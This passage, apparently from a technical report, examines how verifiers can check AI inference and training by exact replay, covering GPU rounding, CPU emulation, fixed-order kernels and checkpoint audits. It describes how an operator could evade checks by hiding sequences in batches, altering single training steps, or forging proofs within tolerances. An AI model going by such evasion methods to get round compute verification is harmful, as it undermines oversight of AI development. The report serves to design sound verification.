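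A verifier can respond to the daily count of alarms rather than to each one. An honest operator averaging 3.2 false alarms a day would reach a threshold of nine on only about 0.6% of days if the alarms were independent. If the operator misreported 0.1% of its records and the test caught every one it sampled, the average would double to 6.4 alarms a day, but the count would reach nine on only about 20% of days. Clustered alarms would make misreporting harder to detect, because honest counts would vary more and the verifier would need a higher threshold.

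False alarms are also expensive for honest operators if each one carries a penalty. In Yao and colleagues' model, a penalty S deters cheap cheating only if

S > (saving from cheating) / (d − q),

where d is the probability of catching a cheated job and q the probability of penalizing an honest one. Suppose cheating saves half the cost of a job, d is 5% and q is 0.3%. The penalty must then be at least 10.6 times the cost of a job, and an honest operator loses an average of 3.2% of its costs to false penalties. As q approaches d, the necessary penalty grows without limit.

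### Sampling with exact replay

Exact replay avoids this trade-off as long as an honest record always reproduces. Every mismatch is then evidence of a false record, and the verifier needs to sample only enough records to find one. If a share p of the records is false, each sampled record is true with probability 1 − p, and all k of them are true with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

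P(detect) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Cankaya calculates that with p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, this probability is 96%. The total number of records barely affects the result as long as it is much larger than the sample. With 6,000 tokens per sequence, the 3,200 checks cover about a hundred-thousandth of the daily traffic that OpenRouter reports.

A statistical test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise at least one alarm on 96% of days even if the operator were honest, so a single alarm would be almost worthless as evidence.

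The formula assumes that each sampled record is an independent chance to find a false one. Cankaya describes the 3,200 sequences as "independently verifiable", but that doesn't make them independently true or false, since they come from only 50 batches. If an operator hides an extra sequence in a batch, the batch size is false for all 64 declared sequences. Suppose that 0.1% of batches are false and the rest are entirely true. The verifier then has 50 chances instead of 3,200, and the detection probability is

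1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%.

At 50 batches a day, getting back to 96% would take 64 days. The verifier could instead take one sequence from each of 3,200 batches, but would then have to run 64 times as many batches. In decode, checking a whole batch takes about as much compute as checking one of its sequences, so checking 3,200 sequences takes the least compute when they come from whole batches, but this is also the weakest way to look for hidden neighbors.

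The formula also assumes that the replay exposes every false record in the sample, which will not always be true because some neighboring batch sizes give identical bits. If a false batch size changed the output only half the time, the effective p would be 0.05%, and 3,200 independent checks would have only an 80% chance of detecting the cheating.

### False alarms in exact replay

An honest operator can also be accused after an exact replay, because any unrecorded departure from the declared set-up may change a bit. In Cankaya's comparison of seven GPU products, all 70 runs at batch size one matched the other runs on the same product. That count alone is consistent with a mismatch rate as high as 4%. The stronger reason to expect a rate near zero is that the known mechanisms are deterministic. Bookkeeping errors or broken hardware could still cause mismatches, and a short test on a few rented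 GPUs would be unlikely to reveal them.

Incorrect records could be the most common cause of false accusations. A 600-token answer takes about 600 decode passes, each with its own batch size. Suppose the operator's software logs one batch size in 100,000 incorrectly, perhaps because a request finished just as the pass began. About 0.6% of answers would then contain an error, and 3,200 checks would include about 19 of them, though some would still match because the wrong batch size gives the same bits. To bring the rate down to 3 in a million answers, the software would have to log no more than about one batch size in 190 million incorrectly. These errors would cluster, because one wrong entry affects every sequence in the batch.

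An unnoticed library update can have a much larger effect. Some updates are harmless, such as the one from CUDA 12.8 to 12.9 on A100s, and Cankaya found that minor firmware differences did not change the outputs either. But software outside the matrix library can also change the results. Cankaya found that the order of addition in PyTorch's normalization step changes between PyTorch versions, and different versions of the mathematics library can return different values for some of the sines and cosines that encode each token's position. An operator who records the CUDA version but overlooks one of these packages could fail nearly every check after that package is updated. The sudden change is easy to recognize, and the verifier can test whether the update caused it by replaying the same records with the other version.

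Atomic additions, such as those in the ExLlama kernel, cause mismatches even when the records are perfect. Even if the verifier rules out this kernel in advance, someone can re-enable it accidentally by turning Marlin off, so the verifier should repeat the determinism test during monitoring.

Silent hardware faults are harder to diagnose. A faulty circuit may return a wrong number without reporting an error, either persistently or only once. The faults that matter here are those that escape the manufacturer's testing or develop later. Defects found in testing are not a concern. NVIDIA, for example, sells the A100 with 108 of its 128 cores active, so it can disable faulty ones and still give every card the same number.

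Cankaya's tests don't provide a fault rate, so the rate used here is hypothetical. If one GPU in 10,000 spoiled every answer it produced, a daily sample of 3,200 answers would contain a bad one about every three days, which is about 30 times as often as a target of one day in a hundred allows.

If the operator records which machine produced each answer, a persistent fault shows up as mismatches that all come from one machine. If the fault is on the verifier's side, a second replay on another GPU will match the prover's record. A single passing fault on the prover's side is harder to identify, because the verifier's replays all agree with each other and disagree with the record, exactly as they would if the operator had misreported that one computation.

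## Can a replay be exact on hardware that does not match?

Exact replay avoids most of the false alarms of a statistical test, but in the experiments so far the verifier needed the prover's type of GPU or one with the same compute capability. A verifier may not own such chips, and in an agreement between rival states it may not trust them. Replay can still be exact without matching chips if the verifier imitates the prover's GPU in software, including every rounding step, or if the prover uses kernels that add numbers in the same order on every machine.

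### A GPU imitated on a CPU

Cankaya wrote an emulator in C and Python that runs entirely on a CPU and predicts the bits an NVIDIA GPU would produce. The test model was Qwen3-4B, whose layers each contain an attention block and a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block transforms each token's numbers using three weight matrices.

The emulator first has to copy the tensor core. A floating-point number consists of digits and an exponent, which sets its size. For each block of products on an A100, the emulator

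1. multiplies the pairs without rounding;
2. finds the largest exponent among the products and the running total;
3. lines up all the numbers with the largest one in a 26-bit window, with 2 bits before the binary point and 24 after it;
4. cuts off any bits beyond the window;
5. adds what remains as integers;
6. cuts the total down to a 32-bit floating-point number.

Integer addition is exact, so the order of the products within a block doesn't affect the result, but the order of the blocks does. If the largest number is 1, the last place in the window is worth 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. A product of 1.5 × 2⁻²⁴ then counts as 2⁻²⁴, as Badash and colleagues measured on an Ampere chip. If the running total has already reached 1,000, the last place is worth 2⁻¹⁵ and the same product counts as zero. The emulator must therefore add the blocks in the same order as the GPU's kernel.

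Cankaya copied the GPU's approximate exponentials, reciprocals and inverse square roots into lookup tables. A 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough to run every one through the GPU and record the result. The table for exponentials is 4 GB. With these tables, the verifier does not need the GPU.

The emulator also has to reproduce details that come from the software. NVIDIA's compiler sometimes merges a multiplication and the following addition into one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. Cankaya found a case in FlashAttention-2 where the multiplication and the addition were in different functions in the source code. The compiler also replaces a division in the normalization step with multiplication by a reciprocal. Whenever the GPU writes 16-bit numbers to memory between two steps, the emulator has to round at the same point.

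Finally, the emulator needs each kernel's order of addition. Cankaya began with CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source matrix library, but PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS, whose code is closed. cuBLAS has an interface that reports which kernel it would run for a given matrix shape, number format and memory layout. Cankaya used it to build a catalogue for each GPU product and assigned every catalogued kernel to one of four orders of addition. Cataloguing the shapes one model uses takes minutes, and hundreds of thousands of entries fit into a few megabytes.

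### What the emulator matched

For the feed-forward block, the emulator's intermediate results and output matched those of the A100, L40, L40S and H100 bit for bit when the GPU used CUTLASS. With texts of 8,000 tokens, one of the block's three matrix multiplications produced about 78 million numbers. For the attention block, Cankaya reports no differences among about 71 million numbers from a 4,000-token text on an A100.

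The catalogue matters most for short texts. At 256 tokens on an L40, 71% of the numbers from the last feed-forward matrix differed from PyTorch's when the emulator followed CUTLASS's order. With the catalogue, the emulator matched cuBLAS exactly on the closely related L40S at every tested length from 100 to 4,000 tokens.

Cankaya ran the whole model only on an A100, with texts of 32 and 250 tokens, and again found no differences. If every block is exact for every input, the whole model is exact too, so the tests of single blocks on longer texts are also evidence about the whole model at those lengths. But the detailed comparisons at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens come from one layer, and other layers could contain unusual values that expose an error in the emulator.

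The known failure is on the H100, where 37.9% of the numbers from the last feed-forward matrix differed at 100 tokens, typically by one or two units in the last place. cuBLAS had chosen a kernel from a closed family called nvjet, whose order of addition the emulator did not reproduce. The differences disappeared at 250 tokens, and Cankaya calls the problem an edge case.

It may be more than that in decode. A decode step for a batch of 64 uses matrices with only 64 rows, compared with 100 rows for a 100-token text in prefill, so decode could use nvjet kernels often. Cankaya's published emulator tests all process whole texts in one pass, so they don't establish that the emulator can reproduce decode. For long prompts, decode is the phase a verifier needs to check for hidden sequences.

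More recent work may close this gap. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng et al., 2026) recovered cuBLAS's orders of addition by running its kernels on chosen inputs. The test fills a sum with zeros except for a large number L, its negative −L, and a number r so small that adding it to L leaves L unchanged. The result is r if L and −L cancel before r is added, and zero if r is added to L first. Moving the numbers to different positions therefore shows where the kernel splits the sum. In one sum of 576 products, r stayed at the beginning while L and −L moved along together. r first survived when the pair reached position 192 and was lost again only when the pair straddled position 384, so the kernel was adding the products in three parts of 192.

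Yang and colleagues used these orders to write their own versions of the kernels. On a GB300, a Blackwell GPU from NVIDIA, they matched cuBLAS bit for bit on 110,753 of 110,813 random 16-bit matrix shapes. On the H100, 99.82% of comparisons matched. They attribute the remaining mismatches to a cuBLAS bug that leaves the last few products out of certain sums. A verifier using an emulator that added those sums correctly would wrongly accuse an honest prover, but PyTorch's ordinary matrix function never triggers the bug.

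The copies ran on the same type of GPU as the originals, so the experiment establishes the order of addition but not whether another chip would round the same way. Combining these orders with Cankaya's model of the H100's tensor core might fix the failure at 100 tokens, but neither paper tests this.

The emulator also doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most frontier models. Cankaya inspected the code of one such model and found only operations that the emulator already includes. That makes an extension plausible, but engines such as vLLM merge the experts' multiplications into a single kernel, and someone would still have to determine the order in which that kernel adds numbers. The emulator works only for NVIDIA GPUs, although other researchers have measured the arithmetic of two generations of AMD chips in a similar way.

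### What Hawkeye guarantees

Badash and colleagues proposed auditing by re-execution in March 2026, three months before Cankaya's paper. A service runs its usual GPU kernels, and an auditor later repeats selected matrix multiplications in a simulator on a CPU. If the simulator is exact, GPU rounding can't explain a mismatch, so the service must have computed something else.

Building the simulator required finding the order in which the tensor core adds numbers. The test fills one group of inputs with large numbers that cancel and the rest with tiny ones. If the chip adds up the group before anything else, the large numbers cancel without wiping out the tiny ones, and the result is the same as if the group had been zero. This test showed that Ampere adds the products in two steps of eight, and Hopper in one step of sixteen.

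The simulator matched the GPUs on all 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices, and the paper also reports success on 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. Badash and colleagues write that the auditor only needs to know which GPU ran the computation, which is true of their test kernels because these call the tensor core directly. With an ordinary library, the auditor also needs to know how the kernel divides longer sums. Cankaya's catalogue and Yang and colleagues' experiments provide this information.

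The guarantee covers matrix multiplication, not attention or a complete model. It also depends on the simulator being correct, because an error in it would make an honest service fail the check. Tests on random matrices can easily miss rare cases. The paper's example comparing the A100 and L40S is also inconsistent with its description of the two chips.

### The cost of emulation

Cankaya estimates the computing power needed from the standard formula for a forward pass:

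operations = 2 × active parameters × tokens.

For a model with 100 billion active parameters (those it uses for each token), replaying a daily sample of 50 batches takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations if each batch has 64 sequences of 6,000 tokens. Finishing that in a day requires 44 trillion operations per second. An AMD EPYC 9965 server CPU can do at most 27 trillion per second in 32-bit arithmetic. If it sustains 60% of that, the verifier needs about three CPUs.

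Cankaya estimates that the pessimistic scenario, with 500 batches and sequences of 100,000 tokens, would need about 275 CPUs. This appears to assume that the chips run at peak speed. At 60% of peak, it would need about 457. Cankaya adds that the estimates for both samples probably need multiplying by at least ten because the emulator has to imitate the GPU's order of addition. That gives at least 30 CPUs for the smaller sample and about 2,750 for the larger one, or nearly 4,600 at 60% of peak.

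The formula also leaves out the multiplications inside attention, which grow with the length of the text. Cankaya estimates that they equal the feed-forward work when the number of tokens in the context is about three times the model's width. For a model with a width of 8,192 numbers per token, that is about 25,000 tokens, so the formula's estimate for 100,000-token texts could be much too low unless the model uses a form of attention that needs less computation.

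The factor of ten is an estimate, and Badash and colleagues' timings suggest that it could be far too small for unoptimized code. Their simulator, imitating an Ampere GPU on an Apple M4 Pro, took 52.5 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in bfloat16, or about 2.6 billion operations per second. At that speed, even Cankaya's smaller sample would need about 17,000 such chips running all day. A server CPU would be faster, but even at 20 times the speed, the sample would need about 850 of them. Badash and colleagues describe their program as a baseline and suggest running an integer version on GPUs, which could cut the time considerably.

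Emulation has an advantage over GPU replay when the verifier is looking for hidden sequences. In a dense model, the contents of neighboring sequences don't affect a sequence's result, so an emulator could compute one sequence from a declared batch of 64, using the order of operations for that batch size, and skip the rest. With about the compute needed to check 50 whole batches, the verifier could instead sample one sequence from each of 3,200 batches, which would expose false batch sizes far more reliably. Cankaya does not test this, and it would require emulating decode.

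### The same order on every machine

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for settling disputes between machines that ran the same computation. The procedure works only if honest machines return the same bits, so the paper introduces RepOps ("reproducible operators"), a library that fixes the order of every floating-point operation.

In a matrix multiplication, a GPU can compute the separate sums in any order without affecting the rounding. RepOps allows this but adds the products within each sum in order, one at a time, instead of splitting long sums among several cores. This leaves many cores idle when the matrices are small, so multiplying 256-by-256 matrices took about three times as long as with PyTorch's usual kernels. Large matrices took about 35% longer on a T4 and 60–70% longer on an RTX 3090.

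The next table shows the extra running time for whole models, compared with PyTorch.

| Model | GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

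These figures understate the overhead for a modern service because both sides of the comparison use 32-bit numbers. RepOps supports only that format, because most GPUs follow the IEEE 754 rounding rules for it. RepOps can't rely on tensor cores, whose built-in order of addition differs between chip generations.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, September 2026) presents ReproFuse, a newer set of fixed-order kernels. The kernels store weights in 16 bits, convert them to 32 bits inside the GPU and multiply them on the ordinary cores instead of tensor cores. Their matrix multiplications took 2.4 times as long as on tensor cores using TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format) at typical decode sizes, and 5.6 times as long in prefill.

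ReproFuse recovers some of the parallelism that RepOps gives up. It splits each long sum into pieces, sums the pieces in parallel, and then combines the subtotals from first to last. The number of pieces depends only on the sum's length, so the order of addition is the same on every GPU, regardless of how many cores it has. On five of six decode-sized multiplications, splitting the sum was 1.9 to 5.6 times as fast as leaving it whole.

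In seven test multiplications, ReproFuse returned identical bits on an A100, an L40S and an H100. Cooper and colleagues then ran three models on four problem sets with greedy decoding, for twelve combinations. In ordinary bfloat16, between 31% and 100% of the answers in each combination differed between at least one pair of GPUs. With ReproFuse, only one answer differed across all twelve combinations.

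A verifier who compares activations would find more mismatches than one who compares tokens. The gap between the top two logits was bit-identical at 98.4% of positions between the A100 and the L40S, but at only 9.6% between the H100 and the other two. ReproFuse fixes the order of operations in the weight multiplications but leaves attention, normalization and sampling to the engine, which uses different kernels on the H100. These differences are usually too small to change a token, but they would change a hash of the activations.

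Higher precision cannot replace a fixed order. Cooper and colleagues also tested LayerCast, a method that computes in 32 bits with NVIDIA's ordinary kernels. At most 0.51% of answers differed between GPUs in any combination, but only 2.3–4.0% of the logit gaps were bit-identical. They found that the number of near-ties that could flip shrinks in proportion to the noise, so ten times the precision cuts flips to about a tenth but does not eliminate them.

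Some pairs of GPUs may be able to produce identical results without giving up tensor cores. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same TF32 tensor-core kernels on three GPUs, the A100 and L40S produced bit-identical results in all nine test cases, while the H100's results differed from both in every case. This supports the earlier suspicion that the A100 and L40S differ in ordinary use because the library chooses different kernels for them. A verifier with L40S cards might be able to replay A100 work exactly by running the A100's kernels, but nobody guarantees the match, and these tests cover only matrix multiplication in one format.

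### Who bears the cost

With emulation, the prover keeps its fast kernels and only has to record the settings that any exact replay needs. The verifier does the extra computing, and the amount depends on the size of the sample, not on the prover's total traffic. Cankaya's smaller sample is about a hundred-thousandth of a day's work. If emulation took 1,000 times as many operations as the original computation, checking that sample would add about 1% to the day's total. Fixed-order operators slow down everything the prover runs, whether or not anyone checks it. RepOps, for example, added 58–98% to the running time of Llama inference on A100s.

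Emulation and fixed-order operators also differ in what they let a verifier detect. An emulator reproduces the rounding pattern of a particular GPU and batch size, so the output is still evidence of both. RepOps is meant to remove that evidence. ReproFuse's weight multiplications are batch-invariant for up to 64 sequences, so, as with other batch-invariant kernels, their results don't reveal undeclared sequences in the same batch. Fixed-order operators therefore suit a customer who wants proof that a supplier ran the right model, but they make hidden work harder for a verifier to detect.

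At frontier scale, an emulator would need to handle mixture-of-experts models, 8-bit and smaller number formats, decode, and sums split across several GPUs. It would also need the prover's custom kernels and regular updates. Yang and colleagues point out that a GPU driver sometimes finishes compiling a kernel when the program loads it, so even a driver update could change the bits. Cankaya has written arithmetic profiles for Blackwell chips, but the published comparisons cover nothing newer than the H100.

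Fixed-order operators would need to cover attention on every type of GPU and work across many GPUs. Arun and colleagues designed RepOps for one GPU per machine and left the rest to future work. One way to support several GPUs would be to split every shared sum into a fixed number of pieces, such as eight, and always combine them in the same order, whether two, four or eight GPUs did the work. Speed is the harder problem, because using these operators would mean giving up tensor cores, which a company running frontier models is unlikely to do voluntarily.

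The prover could instead keep its tensor cores and use kernels with a published order of addition, which the verifier would emulate. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that fixing the order need not make kernels much slower. On large multiplications, their copies of cuBLAS kernels ran at 56–93% of cuBLAS's speed, while kernels that PyTorch's compiler generated with no constraint on the order ran at 61–88%. They also wrote a program that compares compiled kernels and identifies those that must return the same bits. In tests of 51,152 kernel configurations on a GB300, it never wrongly labeled two as equivalent. An operator could use it to search for faster kernels without changing the order that the verifier has to emulate. For attention, however, the program still separates many kernels whose outputs match. It sorted 2,720 configurations into 2,655 groups, although their outputs fell into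 only 266.

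## Does replay work for training as well as for inference?

An agreement that limits AI development would have to cover training, because training produces new models. Baker and colleagues describe a scheme in which physically secured chips rerun parts of declared training jobs, while sensors such as power meters check that the declared jobs account for all the computing a data center did. A customer who pays another company to train a model also has reason to check the work. Replay could help in both cases, but rounding differences can arise in more ways during training than during inference, and they have more time to grow.

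### What training adds

A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of examples and the software computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass then works back through the layers to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. An optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the weights. The next step starts from the adjusted weights, so a rounding difference in one step becomes part of the input to every later step. During inference, a rounding difference in one answer doesn't affect the next customer's, because the weights stay fixed.

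AdamW, a common optimizer, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *REPLAYAUDIT* that a verifier needs these averages as well as the weights, along with the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generators and the position in the data. If any of them is missing, the replay can diverge from the original run even though the weights look right.

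Large models train on many GPUs. Under data parallelism, each GPU computes the gradient for its share of the batch and the system adds up these gradients, so the rounding also depends on the order of addition. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at ByteDance spent three days tracing a mismatch to the network topology, which had changed this order. Changing the number of GPUs can also change the order of the training data, because ordinary data-loading software orders batches differently when the number of workers changes (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026, *OPEN-1B*).

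Atomic additions are rare in the forward pass but a natural choice for some backward kernels. A language model stores one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The forward pass only reads these rows, but in the backward pass every occurrence of a token contributes to the gradient of the same row. If a token occurs 5,000 times in a batch, the GPU must add 5,000 contributions to one row, and atomic additions are the simplest fast way to do that. The same problem arises in the backward pass of attention, where many threads contribute to the gradient for one token. Deterministic versions of these kernels exist, but an operator has to set a flag to turn them on. In another of Zhou and colleagues' cases, engineers took three days to find that someone had left such a flag unset.

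### Why final weights don't match

The most direct check is to repeat the whole run and compare the final weights. This takes as much compute as the original training, and it rejects honest provers whose GPUs are of a different type from the verifier's. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using the same software, data order and random seed, with deterministic kernels turned on. Runs on the same type of GPU matched, but the weights from different types grew further apart as training went on.

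The resulting models were about equally accurate. Srivastava and colleagues report 89.9%, 90.2% and 90.7% for an image classifier with 23 million parameters. But for one test image, one model gave a class a score of 0.69, another gave a different class 0.75, and the third split its score almost evenly among three classes.

Optimizers can enlarge small differences. AdamW divides the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient, and at the first step this ratio is close to +1 or −1 for all but the smallest gradients. If rounding turns a gradient of 0.000001 into −0.000001, the weight moves almost a full step in the opposite direction.

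### Replaying short intervals

The prover usually saves checkpoints during training, and the verifier replays only short stretches between them. Each replay starts from the prover's saved state, so differences from earlier steps can't accumulate. If the prover saves a checkpoint every g steps, replaying up to a randomly chosen step takes (g + 1)/2 steps on average, or three when g is 5.

Xia and colleagues' system, ReplayAudit, applies replay to fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Before training, the two sides fix the base model, the training settings and the rule for choosing which steps to check. During training, the prover creates a record for each step with hashes of the batch and of the complete state before and after the step, and the reported loss, learning rate and size of the weight update. Each record also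 contains a hash of the previous one, so nobody can later change or reorder the records unnoticed. The verifier draws random steps to check only after training ends and the prover seals the whole chain. For each chosen step, the verifier restores the checkpoint before it and replays training up to that step on the same type of accelerator with the same software. Every state, loss and update size along the way must match the records.

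In the tests of exactness, the replays reproduced all 2,100 steps bit for bit: 900 from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 900 from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 300 from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. With deterministic kernels, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models' next-token accuracy was within 0.011 percentage points of their accuracy with ordinary kernels.

Xia and colleagues also planted three violations in a 100-step run of the 7-billion-parameter model: a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The verifier drew ten steps at random, accepted the first seven, then rejected step 35 and stopped. The prover had reported an update size of zero for that step, but the replay gave 0.085. Separate checks aimed at steps 19 and 51 exposed the other two violations, and an honest control passed. The random audit took about 145 seconds,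 and the training took 363. One random draw shows that the procedure works but doesn't give a detection rate.

The chance of detection depends on how many steps the prover altered. If k of N steps are false and the verifier picks s of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. With 200 steps and ten picks, this gives 5% for one false step, 23% for five and 41% for ten. Replaying the steps that lead up to each pick helps. In Xia and colleagues' 200-step runs with five skipped updates, ten random picks would have covered at least one of the five 55% of the time.

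A training run is therefore harder to check by sampling than inference traffic. A prover who misreports 0.1% of its answers leaves false records every day, but a single altered training step may be enough to change a model. The later steps don't expose it, because the prover computes them correctly from the altered weights. In a run of 200 steps, the verifier would have to check 180 to have a 90% chance of including the altered one.

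Xia and colleagues try to improve these odds by drawing four fifths of their picks from the 15% of steps with the most unusual loss change or update size. The table shows how many picks each method needs for a 90% chance of hitting an altered step in a 100-step run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and how long an audit with that many picks took.

| Alteration | Random picks | Audit time | Picks weighted toward unusual steps | Audit time |
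|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate quadrupled at 5 steps | 37 | 265 s | 12 | 135 s |
| Learning rate quadrupled at 10 steps | 20 | 189 s | 6 | 63 s |
| Update skipped at 5 steps | 37 | 265 s | 46 | 365 s |

The weighting slowed the audit for skipped updates because none of the five was among the most unusual steps. The savings are also optimistic, because Xia and colleagues set the number of picks knowing which steps they had altered, and a real verifier wouldn't know this. The prover also reports the losses and update sizes, so it could give ordinary values for the altered steps. Replay would expose the false values only if the verifier happened to choose those steps.

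Most of the prover's overhead comes from determinism. On the 7-billion-parameter model, deterministic kernels made each step 13% slower with texts of 512 tokens and 50% slower with texts of 2,048 tokens. Hashing the states and saving the records added less than 1%. This overhead applies to the whole run, even if the verifier checks only a small part of it.

The method is harder to apply to full training than these figures suggest. A LoRA checkpoint for the 7-billion-parameter model took only 61 megabytes. If a prover trained all 7 billion weights and stored them and both AdamW averages in 32 bits, one checkpoint would take 84 gigabytes. Saving one every five steps would take a lot of storage, and saving them less often would lengthen each replay. The audit of that model also ran on a single GPU, so it didn't test whether replay can reproduce gradient sums across GPUs.

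ReplayAudit has a separate checker that uses integers instead of floating-point numbers, so the order of addition doesn't matter and the verifier can use different hardware. Xia and colleagues tested it only on a two-layer toy model with a width of 64. In their experiments with larger models, integer arithmetic overflowed and couldn't represent a wide enough range of values, so the main system uses floating point.

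### Determinism in production training

Evidence from larger jobs comes from debugging. Zhou and colleagues built OpGuard to help ByteDance's engineers find faults by comparing two training runs bit by bit. It attaches a small kernel to operations such as attention and normalization, and the kernel reduces each input and output to a short fingerprint. Another program then compares the fingerprints logged by the two runs and reports the first operation where they differ. The fingerprint is an XOR of the data, which takes little compute but is easy to forge, so a verifier facing a hostile prover would need a cryptographic hash.

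Exact replay of training is possible at large scale, at least for an operator who designs the system for it. Two honest runs match only if they perform the same arithmetic, so OpGuard fixes the random seeds, the data order, the library's choice of kernels and the order in which GPUs combine their gradients. Zhou and colleagues found that this was enough to align runs from code versions several changes apart, and even from different training frameworks. They used OpGuard on jobs with up to 512 accelerators. They also cite PaLM, a language model with up to 540 billion parameters, which Google set up so that training would produce identical bits when resumed from any checkpoint.

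Zhou and colleagues deliberately leave in place any variation in a custom kernel's output bits that comes from thread order. They treat it as a bug, and production training contained several such bugs. In one vision-language run on about a thousand GPUs, an alarm went off after more than 3,000 steps, and experts spent five days looking for the cause. The backward kernel for the token rows had a race condition that corrupted a few rows when rare patterns of tokens appeared. At the first step where the two runs being compared visibly differed, their losses were 0.00001 apart. The engineers estimated that finding the fault with OpGuard took about 15 minutes.

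An honest prover with this bug would fail a replay of the affected steps. Running the software twice beforehand catches a kernel like ExLlama immediately, but it could easily miss a race that occurs only with rare tokens. About half of the 11 production cases that Zhou and colleagues document in detail involved a race, missing synchronization or a nondeterministic kernel.

Faulty hardware was also a problem in practice. OpGuard identified 21 machines that silently computed wrong numbers after passing their manufacturers' health checks. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many machines they monitored, so the fault rate is unknown, but the finding confirms that an honest operator can produce such mismatches. One failure appeared in a run on 1,024 machines but not in a replay on 512, because the replay left out the faulty machine.

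A verifier must also choose what to compare. When engineers first used OpGuard on a new model or type of hardware, they typically found two to ten harmless differences, for example in padding that the model never reads, and wrote a rule to ignore each one. In an agreement between rivals, the two sides would have to settle these exceptions in advance.

The comparison itself slowed training by 25–44% in the usual mode and by 78–94% when it covered every operation. A mode that checks only communication between machines slowed it by about 1%.

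### Checking on a different type of GPU

Srivastava and colleagues proposed an early way to replay training exactly across GPU types. The original run and the replay both compute in 64 bits and round to 32 bits after each layer. GPU differences usually affect only the last digits of the 64-bit result, which the rounding removes. The method fails when the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For instance, if one GPU computes 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3.

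The prover therefore logs its rounding decisions. For each number close enough to a rounding boundary, the prover records whether it rounded up or down, and the verifier rounds the same way if its result is on the other side. For all other numbers, the prover records a neutral entry and the verifier rounds as usual. Five entries fit in one byte because each has three possible values, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and a byte has 256 possible values.

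The method produced identical weights for every pairing of an A40, a Titan XP and an RTX 2080 Ti. Both models were small. The image classifier was trained from scratch, and GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, was fine-tuned on Shakespeare. Logging made training take 1.2–1.4 times as long for the prover and 1.3–1.7 times as long for the verifier.

Storage is the main obstacle. The compressed log took 96 megabytes per step for the image classifier and 20 megabytes for GPT-2. Each GPT-2 step processed only 512 tokens, so one pass through the 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare would produce about 43 gigabytes of logs for a model whose weights take up half a gigabyte. At the same rate, training on a trillion tokens would produce 39 million gigabytes.

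The verifier needed only about 21 of the roughly 92 million entries logged at each step of GPT-2's training, but the prover can't tell in advance which ones a different GPU will need. Coarser rounding helps because the two GPUs' results are less likely to fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. When Srivastava and colleagues dropped five or six more bits, the verifier needed no corrections in their tests, and the models' accuracy didn't change. A larger model would round many more values, so there would be many more chances for the results to differ.

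More recent work fixes the order of operations instead. Donaghy and colleagues used RepOps, the fixed-order library from *Verde*, to train Open-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter language model. They released its data, its code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone should be able to replay a step on a single NVIDIA GPU, a CPU or an Apple chip and match the training cluster's result bit for bit.

To achieve this, the system fixes the order of additions inside each kernel and also combines gradients across GPUs in a set order that one device can follow by itself. The training data forms one numbered sequence of text windows, W₀, W₁, W₂, .... With R groups of GPUs, window m goes to group m mod R, so changing R changes which group processes a window but not which step uses it. Random numbers come from a formula that uses only the seed and the position, because the built-in generators of different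 chips give different numbers for the same seed. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes every other chip do the same.

Open-1B is far larger than Srivastava and colleagues' models and needs no rounding logs, but it is still small by current standards. RepOps also slowed training considerably in Arun and colleagues' tests. Open-1B probably reduces this slowdown by multiplying 8-bit integers, but Donaghy and colleagues had to adjust the model's design to keep training stable at that precision. Replaying the whole run on one machine would be impractical, so they want many volunteers to check different steps.

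### Tolerances instead of exact matches

A statistical test would spare the prover this overhead, but the evidence that such tests work is much weaker for training than for inference. The best-known scheme, proof-of-learning, dates from 2021. The prover saves its weights regularly, and the verifier replays the training between some of these saves and accepts the saved weights if they are within a set distance of its own. Srivastava and colleagues cite several later papers in which researchers forged such proofs by exploiting this tolerance. Xia and colleagues say that a prover could also make small changes within the tolerance at many steps, and that these could add up.

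Zhou and colleagues compared OpGuard, which uses exact matching, with TTrace, a debugging tool that flags differences larger than a learned threshold. TTrace flagged 11 of ByteDance's 20 production bugs, while OpGuard led the engineers to all 20. The comparison is biased toward OpGuard because engineers had already used it on these bugs. Still, TTrace missed the bugs that corrupted only a few numbers. A careful cheat might also change only a few numbers, though neither tool was tested against an adversary.

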